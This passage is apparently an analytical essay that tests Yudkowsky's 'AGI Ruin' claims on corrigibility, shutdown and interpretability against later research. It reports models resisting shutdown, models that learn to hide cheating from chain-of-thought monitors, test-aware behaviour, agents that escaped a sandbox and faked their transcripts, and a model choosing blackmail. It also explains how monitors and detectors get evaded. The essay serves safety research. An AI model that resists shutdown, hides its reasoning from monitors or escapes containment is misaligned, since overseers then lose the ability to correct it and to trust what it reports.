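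MIRI expected this secrecy to reduce feedback from other scientists, make recruiting harder, and leave donors with less to judge the organisation by. By late 2019, MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

In the same statement, which MIRI published in its 2020 update, Soares said the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive, but he didn't know why. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be inherently too hard, or the theory behind the programme might be wrong. Some colleagues left. Others tried to rescue the programme, because many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for its theory. MIRI continued its other research, including agent foundations, but kept most of that private too.

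Outsiders can therefore check that MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme, but not what they tried or how well they tried it. Soares gave bad execution as one of three explanations for the failure, and outsiders can't rule it out, so the failure is weak evidence about alignment in general. The programme was also an attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent. Its failure removed one possible way to avoid the problems of training, but didn't show that those problems are unsolvable.

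### The shutdown problem

One of MIRI's failures is fully public. In item 23 of the June list, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't actively try to get itself shut down, and hadn't found one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) described that attempt in *Corrigibility*, where they defined a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off.

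An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't achieve much once it's off. Soares and colleagues thought that penalising resistance would only encourage the AI to search for forms of manipulation that the penalty didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted an AI that had no reason to resist.

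The model has three steps. The AI acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. It has a normal goal for when nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal for when somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how much the shutdown goal should be worth.

Suppose an AI earns 10 points for finishing its normal work, and there's an even chance that somebody presses the button first. The AI could also block the button or press it itself, and either would take 1 point off its score. The table shows its expected score for each choice.

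| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

At 4 points the AI blocks the button, and at 16 it presses the button. Wanting to be shut down can be dangerous too, because an AI that can't reach the button might do something terrible so that people press it. At 10 points, the AI leaves the button alone. Any value between 8 and 12 would work, because the AI loses a point by meddling. If it lost only 0.1 points, the safe range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.2, so for an AI that loses little by manipulating people, the value has to be almost exactly 10.

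The balance also has to move. If the AI has some good luck and its normal work is suddenly worth 100 points, then 10 points for shutting down is far too little. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people destroy it, and Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, used a version of this idea. When somebody presses the button, the AI gets a correction on top of its shutdown score:

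correction = (expected normal score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does)

The AI recalculates the correction for each action it considers. If an action leads to an expected 10 points without a press and 4 with one, the correction is 6, and both cases are worth 10. If the expected points without a press rise to 100, the correction rises to 96. The AI therefore never gains by giving up points just to make a press more or less likely.

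Soares and colleagues had five requirements, and utility indifference meets only some of them.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Shut down when somebody presses the button | Met |
| Don't prevent a press | Only partly met |
| Don't cause a press | Only partly met |
| Build other agents only if they obey the button too | Not met |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Met, but the AI acts as if nobody will ever press the button |

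The fourth requirement fails because the correction offsets the penalty for any damage. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery, and connecting the machines to the shutdown button would lower its score for normal work by 0.01 points. With the connection, the expected score is 9.99 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does, so the correction is 5.99 and the total is 9.99 either way. Without it, the machines would keep running after a press, which scores −1,000 under the shutdown goal. But the correction is then 1,010, so the total is 10 either way, and the AI leaves out the connection because the total is 0.01 points higher without it.

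The second and third requirements fail because the AI can expect a higher score if it influences when the button is pressed. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction would make a press worth 10 too, so the AI builds the arm. By the same reasoning, if it knew that its programmers would shut it down after something it considered wonderful, it would have a reason to change their minds beforehand.

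Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem was more fundamental to the method. They also pointed out that nobody could say how many resources an AI should devote to keeping itself easy to shut down. The amount can't be unlimited, because the AI might then use everything it had to check the button again and again.

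In item 24, Yudkowsky described this as part of a choice between two kinds of AI. The first wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so it never needs correcting, but he thought human values were far too complicated to get right on the first try. The second accepts correction even though its goals differ somewhat from people's. He thought this was less hopeless but still unworkable, because competently pursuing almost any goal leads an AI to resist correction. He compared it to teaching a system to understand addition and then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. Training might achieve this for the sums in the training set, but he expected the exception to break on unfamiliar ones.

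*Corrigibility* argues convincingly that the method it tested fails, but it doesn't prove that every method must. Its conclusion suggests that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Seven years later, Yudkowsky was treating the lack of a solution as a sign of how deep the problem went, though this would be stronger evidence if many people had been looking for one.

### Later attempts at an AI that accepts shutdown

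Utility indifference is fragile because an ordinary agent ranks every outcome on one scale. If two outcomes are equal, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that can lack a preference between two outcomes even after one improves slightly.

Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single set of scores fits these preferences. Thornley's agent has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It chooses at random between futures of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

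Suppose an AI gets 5 points if people shut it down early and 20 if they shut it down late. Resisting loses it 1 point either way but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%. An ordinary agent expects 6.5 points if it allows shutdown and 17.5 if it resists, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares 5 with 4 for an early shutdown and 20 with 19 for a late one. Resisting is worse in both cases, so it allows shutdown. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die.

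The argument assumes that an agent must give something up to resist shutdown, and Thornley accepts that there are exceptions. An agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Or it might reason that resisting and surviving would be a sign that it had great power and could make many more paperclips. Thornley thinks people can deal with the first case by having several ways to shut an agent down. He expects agents in the second case to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after hardly trying would be an even stronger sign of power.

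Thornley is less convincing on the requirement that utility indifference failed to meet. He argues that an agent can copy itself perfectly, so its copies would accept shutdown too, and that if it tried to build a different kind of AI, it would face an alignment problem of its own. But the software for the heavy machinery isn't a copy of the agent, and his rule gives the agent no reason to give up even a hundredth of a point to connect that software to the button.

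Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested the training method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing the same length of run. For example, if it had chosen a long run twice, they multiplied its third reward by 0.9 for another long run and by about 1.11 for a short one. They also kept the agent from remembering its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to choose the length at random.

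On grids they hadn't seen before, agents trained with the method scored about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means choosing the shorter and longer runs equally often. Ordinary agents scored 0. The trained agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had chosen. A small language model learned the same behaviour from written descriptions of the game, choosing the longer run in 436 of 1,000 tests.

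Cullen and colleagues then gave language models a choice between two options. One had a higher expected reward but involved influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The other kept the oversight and gave a higher reward for any given length of run. Ordinary models chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and specially trained ones did so 47% of the time. This is a big improvement, but under Thornley's theory the figure should be zero, because the kind of agent he describes would always take the second option. At 47%, the trained models look more like agents that have learned to choose between lengths at random.

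Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method sacrifices too much usefulness. If pressing the delay button gave an agent time to collect a thousand more coins, the trained agent would still skip it about half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured usefulness only relative to the length the agent had chosen. Thornley argues that in the real world, where shutdown is uncertain, such agents could still make long-term investments, and his co-authors plan to test this.

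Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard as MIRI believed. His dog drops disgusting things when he tells it to, even though it would rather eat them. Similarly, an AI that cares at all about what people want might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. An urgent request would also be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad accepts that AIs won't always do what people want, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him without being a danger to him. But he thinks that is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

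Soares and colleagues had considered a similar case, an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and treats complaints as information about how to do it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anybody who tried to stop it drugging people. An AI that learns from requests is safe only if it has roughly the right idea of what requests are evidence for. Thorstad is right that this idea needn't be perfect. But the main reason to want a corrigible AI is to have some protection if its other goals turn out badly wrong, and his argument assumes that they aren't.

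Experiments on current models partly support each side. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the models stopped resisting.

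These models seem mostly to have been trying to finish their assigned task, which is very different from plotting to survive. Nothing serious was at stake in the test, but it does show that a model can learn to work around a shutdown without anyone intending it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests, which should let researchers study the problem in more varied situations.

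Other researchers have relaxed MIRI's requirements or changed the model. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anybody. This deliberately breaks the rule that an AI must not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Goldstein argues that the AI is less dangerously prone to manipulating people into shutting it down than MIRI thought. Rubi Hudson's 2025 proposal, summarised by Cullen and colleagues, is to train agents to act as if they could refuse any shutdown request without penalty, and then to accept the request when it comes.

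*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game in which a person sends the AI their preferences along with an instruction about shutdown, and the AI can defer, block its own shutdown or cause it. Non-Archimedean utilities allow some things to matter so much that no amount of anything else makes up for them. But the AI in this game already aims to satisfy human preferences, so the model leaves out the difficulty of giving it that aim.

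Item 23 has therefore held up less well than item 24. Thornley's proposal is close to the coherent formula that MIRI couldn't find, though it has exceptions and covers only part of corrigibility. Nobody has shown that training can make a very capable AI follow it in situations very different from those it was trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect, but haven't yet tested, that a simple rule trainers can easily check will carry over to such situations better than human values would.

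### What MIRI thought of everyone else

In the last seven items of the June list, Yudkowsky explained why he didn't expect others to succeed where MIRI had failed. He argued that the field selected for people who chose problems they could appear to solve, because they could then publish a paper and get more funding. In his view, hardly anyone had a reason to pick a harder problem and fail at it. He also thought people in the field couldn't tell real progress from fake, so extra money wouldn't help much.

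In most sciences, overconfident newcomers eventually discover how hard their problem is. The organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improvement in machines in one summer. They were badly wrong, but the field could learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky thought nobody would be able to learn from an equivalent mistake with AGI, so researchers should be as cynical as old veterans from the start.

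Yudkowsky had little hope that hiring geniuses from other fields for $5 million each would help, because they had proved themselves on problems where it quickly becomes clear who is right. He preferred to promise large rewards that would be paid once somebody had produced good work. He also complained that there was no written plan for survival, and that nobody else had written a list like his, though he had wanted somebody to replace him for years. He wrote that in a world that was going to survive, half of the people who went into string theory would have gone into alignment.

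Christiano agreed in his June 2022 reply that many alignment projects don't make progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards whatever is easiest to work on. But he rejected the idea that only Yudkowsky could have written his list. He said that a report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described at least ten technical difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's, about half of which weren't on the list.

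A commenter under the list answered the complaint about plans by arguing that researchers who expect a gradual takeoff do have a plan, though they might be wrong about takeoff. These researchers expect many projects to catch failures early and spread good methods, so they don't plan for one decisive act.

The claim that researchers choose easy problems is plausible, since academics in every field have the same incentives. But it's hard to disprove, because solving a problem can always be taken as proof that it wasn't one of the hard ones. MIRI's leaders weren't especially good at recognising progress themselves, since in 2018 they were excited about a programme they gave up on two years later. MIRI was fairer in its 2024 update, where it counted its own work among the research that had made little progress.

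### Two plans that Soares criticised

Soares tried to be more specific in his July 2022 review. He described each plan as he understood it and asked how it would handle the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly reach far beyond its training.

The first is ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. ARC imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and stick a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI might know this, so people want to train it to answer honestly when they ask whether the diamond is still there. But they can check its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, an AI that says what it knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would say, so both do equally well in training.

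To pass Soares's test, a method that elicits honest answers from today's AI must also keep working through the left turn. ARC had tried to prepare for something similar by having one researcher propose a training method and another describe a plausible way for it to fail, including cases where the AI understands the world through concepts that no human has. ARC dropped a proposal as soon as it found a plausible failure. It also held a contest in early 2022 and paid $274,000 for promising ideas, but none of them solved the problem.

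ARC's contest is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's description of a field that picks problems it can publish on and can't recognise failure. ARC chose a very hard problem, had a strict test for proposed answers, and rejected those that failed it. The contest was also fairly similar to the rewards for finished work that he had recommended. But it also supports the broader verdict that alignment efforts were failing, because a serious attempt at a central problem ended without a solution.

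The second plan came from Armstrong, who had helped write *Corrigibility*. In MIRI's 2020 update, which lists him as a research associate, he argued that many safety problems are really one problem, how an AI behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. He later founded a company to work on this under the name "concept extrapolation". In one of its tests, a program is trained on pictures of smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written on them and sad faces with the word "SAD". It could be learning to classify the faces or the words, and the difference shows only when the two conflict, as in a smiling face marked "SAD". The aim is for the program to identify both possibilities in advance.

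Soares summarised the plan as getting the AI to ask people about ambiguous cases, and didn't think it addressed the central difficulty. Armstrong replied under the review that asking people was only a minor part of the plan. He wanted an AI to generate several ways of extending its goals to new situations, including at least one that humans could survive, and then to choose safely among them. He apologised for failing again to explain this.

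Soares had therefore partly criticised a plan that Armstrong didn't have. Armstrong's actual plan addresses something close to the left turn, since it is about how goals carry over to new situations. But Armstrong was just as gloomy as Soares about the state of the research. He wrote that almost nobody had done useful work on how an AI could generate these options. His company's simple results with happy faces, which are far from what an AI running a country would need, seemed to him, depressingly, to be the best in the world.

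These exchanges suggest that Soares was too quick to say that researchers were missing the hard part, at least in these two cases. He had better grounds for saying that few people were working on it and that they had made little progress.

### A more hopeful critic

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion about the field in 2023 but did not share MIRI's pessimism about the alignment problem itself. He estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research, compared with perhaps 100,000 working on machine learning. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 employees were on the team trying to align superhuman systems.

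He was more worried by the research itself. He respected Christiano but thought ARC had moved on to elaborate mathematics, even though progress in deep learning had nearly always come from experiments. He doubted that work like Olah's would explain a network well enough in time. The standard method of training on human ratings worked for current models, but people wouldn't be able to reliably rate a superhuman model's work. He was also very sceptical of MIRI's decision theory.

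Aschenbrenner thought the most plausible plan was to keep improving the methods that already worked, and then have AIs help with the research. He found it embarrassing that this was the best anybody had. The plan might succeed, but it depended on AI progressing slowly enough, and it might leave developers unsure whether their newest system was safe, when a wrong guess could be fatal.

Still, he considered alignment solvable and described himself as quite optimistic. He argued that the effort so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution was almost no evidence about how hard alignment is. He wanted the best machine learning researchers to work on the problem in projects costing billions of dollars, like the American programme that quickly produced COVID-19 vaccines.

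This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of progress as proof that the problem is nearly impossible. It fits Soares's complaint that hardly anyone was working on the central problem, but conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that more money would produce mostly noise.

Aschenbrenner proposed experiments in response. If researchers can build small versions of the hard problems, they can find out which methods work, and a large field can make progress without everyone in it having Yudkowsky's judgement. This depends on the small versions resembling the real problems closely enough, which Yudkowsky denied in his June list.

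## What interpretability could and could not show

The long-term hope of interpretability research is that researchers could look inside a dangerous AI and read what it was aiming at, so they would depend much less on small models of the problem. In the June list, Yudkowsky gave three reasons not to count on this. Nobody could tell from a system's internal numbers whether it was planning to kill people (item 25). A warning wouldn't save anyone, because the developer wouldn't know how to build a safe system instead and its rivals would carry on (item 26). And training a system until it stopped triggering warnings would partly teach it to hide its thoughts (item 27).

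If developers had a perfect tool for reading a system's intentions, item 25 would be false, but item 26 could still be true, because they could know exactly what is wrong with a system and still not know how to build a better one.

### What anyone could read in 2022

When a language model processes text, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. Any information the model has extracted from the text must be in those numbers, but nobody chose what each number stands for. Chris Olah's team at Anthropic wanted to find out what they stand for. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the team's 2021 aim, which was to take a network apart much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The team hoped this might even help people anticipate safety problems in models that had not yet been built.

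By spring 2022 the team had explained a few mechanisms, mostly in very small models. One mechanism finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had predicted that Olah would get "far too little" done, far too late. He pictured researchers facing a dangerous AI with nothing but an interesting attention pattern (a chart of which earlier words a layer draws on) when they needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them. He repeated the complaint in item 25.

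That was a fair description of 2022. But the remark about Olah was also a forecast of how fast the research would move, and researchers have since gone well beyond attention patterns.

### Splitting activations into features

The individual numbers in a network's activations are hard to interpret, partly because the network seems to represent more concepts than it has numbers. It can do this by representing each concept as a pattern across many numbers, called a direction, and letting these patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to separate the overlapping patterns.

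The autoencoder takes an activation *x* and computes a much longer list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the activation by multiplying each strength by that feature's direction *d*ᵢ and adding up the results, which gives x̂ = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. Leaving out some details, training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and name it.

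Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: "cooking" with direction (1, 0), "France" with direction (0, 1), and "deception" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be 3 units of cooking plus 4 of France, or 5 units of deception. Both rebuild it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty on total strength favours deception, even if the text was a French recipe. The method relies on a sensible guess that only a few concepts are active in a network at a time.

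Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that this works on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for errors in computer code and for deception. When they forced the bridge feature to a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature affected the model's output and didn't merely correlate with mentions of the bridge.

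Finding a deception feature in a model doesn't show that the model deceives anybody, because a model needs some representation of deception to follow a spy novel. Researchers had found roughly which concepts the model represents, but answering item 25 would require knowing how the model combines them into thoughts.

Anthropic's researchers got closer in March 2025, when they traced how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it picked the rhyme before it wrote the line. The model was planning without writing the plan down, though only a few words ahead. The researchers estimated that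 their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The search for a planted motive

Testing item 25 directly requires a model that is hiding something and researchers who know what it is, so that they can check the answers. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a test in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even where those systems were mistaken. The resulting model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, all with that single motive. They also trained it not to admit to the motive.

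Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but couldn't inspect its internals or training data, did not find it.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave it to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the motive 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, the agent guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were crucial to the agents' success. The figures may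 slightly overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic used the same game while developing them.

This is much better than anything available in 2022, but the tools helped indirectly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they mostly helped investigators trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. A motive that arose by accident might not be traceable to any such data.

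The method in that study tries to read the motive directly. It uses three copies of a language model:

1. The first copy processes some text, and the researchers take an activation from it.
2. The second copy turns the activation into a written explanation.
3. The third copy sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a good explanation should contain enough information to rebuild the activation. In the same hidden-motive game, agents that had this tool but no access to the data that planted the motive succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

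The tool also found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, a suspicion nobody had planted. Anthropic puts its models through staged dilemmas before release, and the models sometimes write that they suspect a test. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Claude never wrote this, but the tool's explanations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. This matters for anyone who judges a model by its behaviour in tests.

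Researchers can sometimes check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In an experiment that nobody could have done in 2022, Anthropic's researchers found internal directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognising a test and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites this work as an influential example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

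The explanations can be wrong, however. One described a phrase about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Readers can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but it's much harder to tell when an explanation credits the model with a thought it didn't have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or even readable. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so monitoring everything a model does takes too much compute.

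### What a clean result is worth

Finding a hidden motive is easier than showing that there isn't one. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden motive, and their audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining risk depends on how often the audit detects such motives when they exist.

| Chance that the audit finds an existing motive | Chance of a hidden motive after a clean audit |
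|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first three rows roughly match the results for single agents, pooled agents and human teams. Even the human figure, which comes from four teams and one model, would leave more than a quarter of the original risk. These calculations also assume that a real motive is as easy to find as a planted one. A capable AI that knew about the audits might hide its motive better, and nobody knows how often audits would succeed in that case.

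*AuditBench* shows how much the success rate of finding hidden behavior in models can vary. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of fourteen hidden habits, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had another AI write many opening passages and let the model continue them as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat conversation by more than about two percentage points.

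The agent was part of the problem. In one case, an autoencoder found features for programming contest formats, which was a good clue because the model tended to fake solutions to programming problems. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never identified the behavior. Better investigators might get more from the same tools. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves unusually readable traces in a model, so real problems may be harder to find than these.

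### Why two leading teams changed direction

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a far simpler method, a linear probe, at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe multiplies each activation value by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders as a result. *Sparse Coding*, part of a review of AI safety research, lists the report among several critiques, including one that found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. The review estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working on the approach full time.

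Probes are limited by their need for labelled examples. Researchers have plenty of harmful requests to train them on, but no genuine examples of an AI plotting to take over. They can stage some, but then they have to hope that real plotting looks similar inside the model. This relies on the same generalization from safe situations to dangerous ones that makes training unreliable.

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now picks practical safety problems and measures whether its methods help to solve them. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

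Lindsey's main reason for this was that Anthropic needs interpretability to investigate real misbehaviour by its models, and those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The original aim does look further off than it did in 2021, but the team wouldn't offer its tools for these investigations if it expected nothing from them.

Researchers haven't settled on the right basic unit of analysis. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap went back to individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, though earlier researchers had mostly thought neurons too muddled to interpret. They found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that they need no labels and help an auditor find hidden behaviour. If this holds up on the largest models, researchers could do without many of the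 tools developed in the past three years.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suggests how far practice still lags behind research. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their closed environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. More than four years after the June 2022 list, they were still relying on the AI's own account of itself. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examined the two main reports on the incident and found the word "interpretability" in neither METR's 91 pages nor OpenAI's 51. METR also couldn't question the main model involved.

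Taken literally, the claim in item 25 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that nobody has any idea what is going on inside AI models is out of date. But its main point was that researchers couldn't tell whether a model was planning to kill people. They can now sometimes detect motives that other researchers have planted in small models, but they can't yet reliably establish that a model has no such motives.

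### Training against the detector

According to item 27, using a detector of bad thoughts in training rewards the model both for having fewer bad thoughts and for having ones the detector misses.

Training a model against a detector that catches every open plan to cheat can still teach the model to hide its plans, if the detector is poor at catching hidden ones. In a made-up example, a model earns 10 points for cheating on a task and 6 for doing it honestly, and it loses 8 points whenever the detector catches it cheating. A model that plans its cheating openly is always caught, so it ends up with 2 points. Hiding the plan makes the work clumsier, which loses the model 1 point, and the detector catches hidden plans with probability *q*, so hidden cheating earns 9 − 8*q* points on average. Honest work earns the most only if *q* is above 37.5%.

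Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran a direct test in 2025. They took a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers, and trained it with rewards on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program quit before the checks it would have failed, and it often stated the plan openly in its working. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read this working and 60% when it saw only the actions.

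The researchers then penalised the model whenever GPT-4o found bad intentions in its written reasoning. A little of this training made the model more honest and more capable. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down that it meant to, which made the monitor nearly useless.

Google later ran much the same experiment by mistake, when a penalty for taking shortcuts in a training run also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anybody who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

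These results support Yudkowsky's prediction, which he made before developers were training models in this way. But both results are about written reasoning, while item 27 is about reading thoughts. A model can change the wording of its written reasoning while the computation underneath stays much the same. Activations are the computation itself, so to hide a plan from a tool that reads them, a model would have to compute the plan in a different form, and that is probably harder.

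A model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to evade it, because training adjusts the whole network, and a penalty based on activations would change the same activations that the detector reads. Shone and Dunlap offer a hint of this problem in their study of methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. They found that most of these methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is another case in which training removed a symptom more easily than its cause, although nobody had trained those models against an interpretability tool, and such a tool helped expose the hidden knowledge.

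Developers can avoid the worst of this by keeping the detector out of training and using it only to check the result. But if they try one fix after another and keep the first that passes, they can still end up with one that only hides the problem. Suppose 20% of fixes solve the problem, 10% hide it from the detector and the rest do nothing. A fix that passes then has a two in three chance of being real. If the problem is harder, so that only 5% of fixes solve it and 30% hide it, the chance falls to one in seven. Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence when real fixes are hard to find, as Yudkowsky expected them to be.

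Written reasoning is also getting less informative for reasons other than penalties. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Henry, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakery, all small-scale, and METR couldn't rule out having missed better attempts.

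The trend is towards relying more on activations, where interpretability tools are least mature. Anthropic has reported finding a kind of workspace inside Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output, so there is at least something for better tools to read.

### What developers do with a warning

In the April post, Yudkowsky imagined how DeepMind would respond to a warning. Somebody uses Olah's methods to suggest, very speculatively, that the system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows. They carry on because the evidence is uncertain, rivals are close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the pessimists are right. Then the warning signal disappears. Yudkowsky didn't explain why, but item 27 provides an obvious reason.

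No developer has publicly reported a warning that serious, so the story remains untested, but there have been several smaller warnings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. It withdrew the update within days and said it had made the wrong decision. Anthropic also knew from its own tests that Claude Opus 4 sometimes chose blackmail, and it published the finding and released the model.

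Warnings from a model's internals have had a similar reception. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, a tool that translates activations into text indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. This was a small version of the signal in Yudkowsky's story. Anthropic still later gave selected organisations access to the model.

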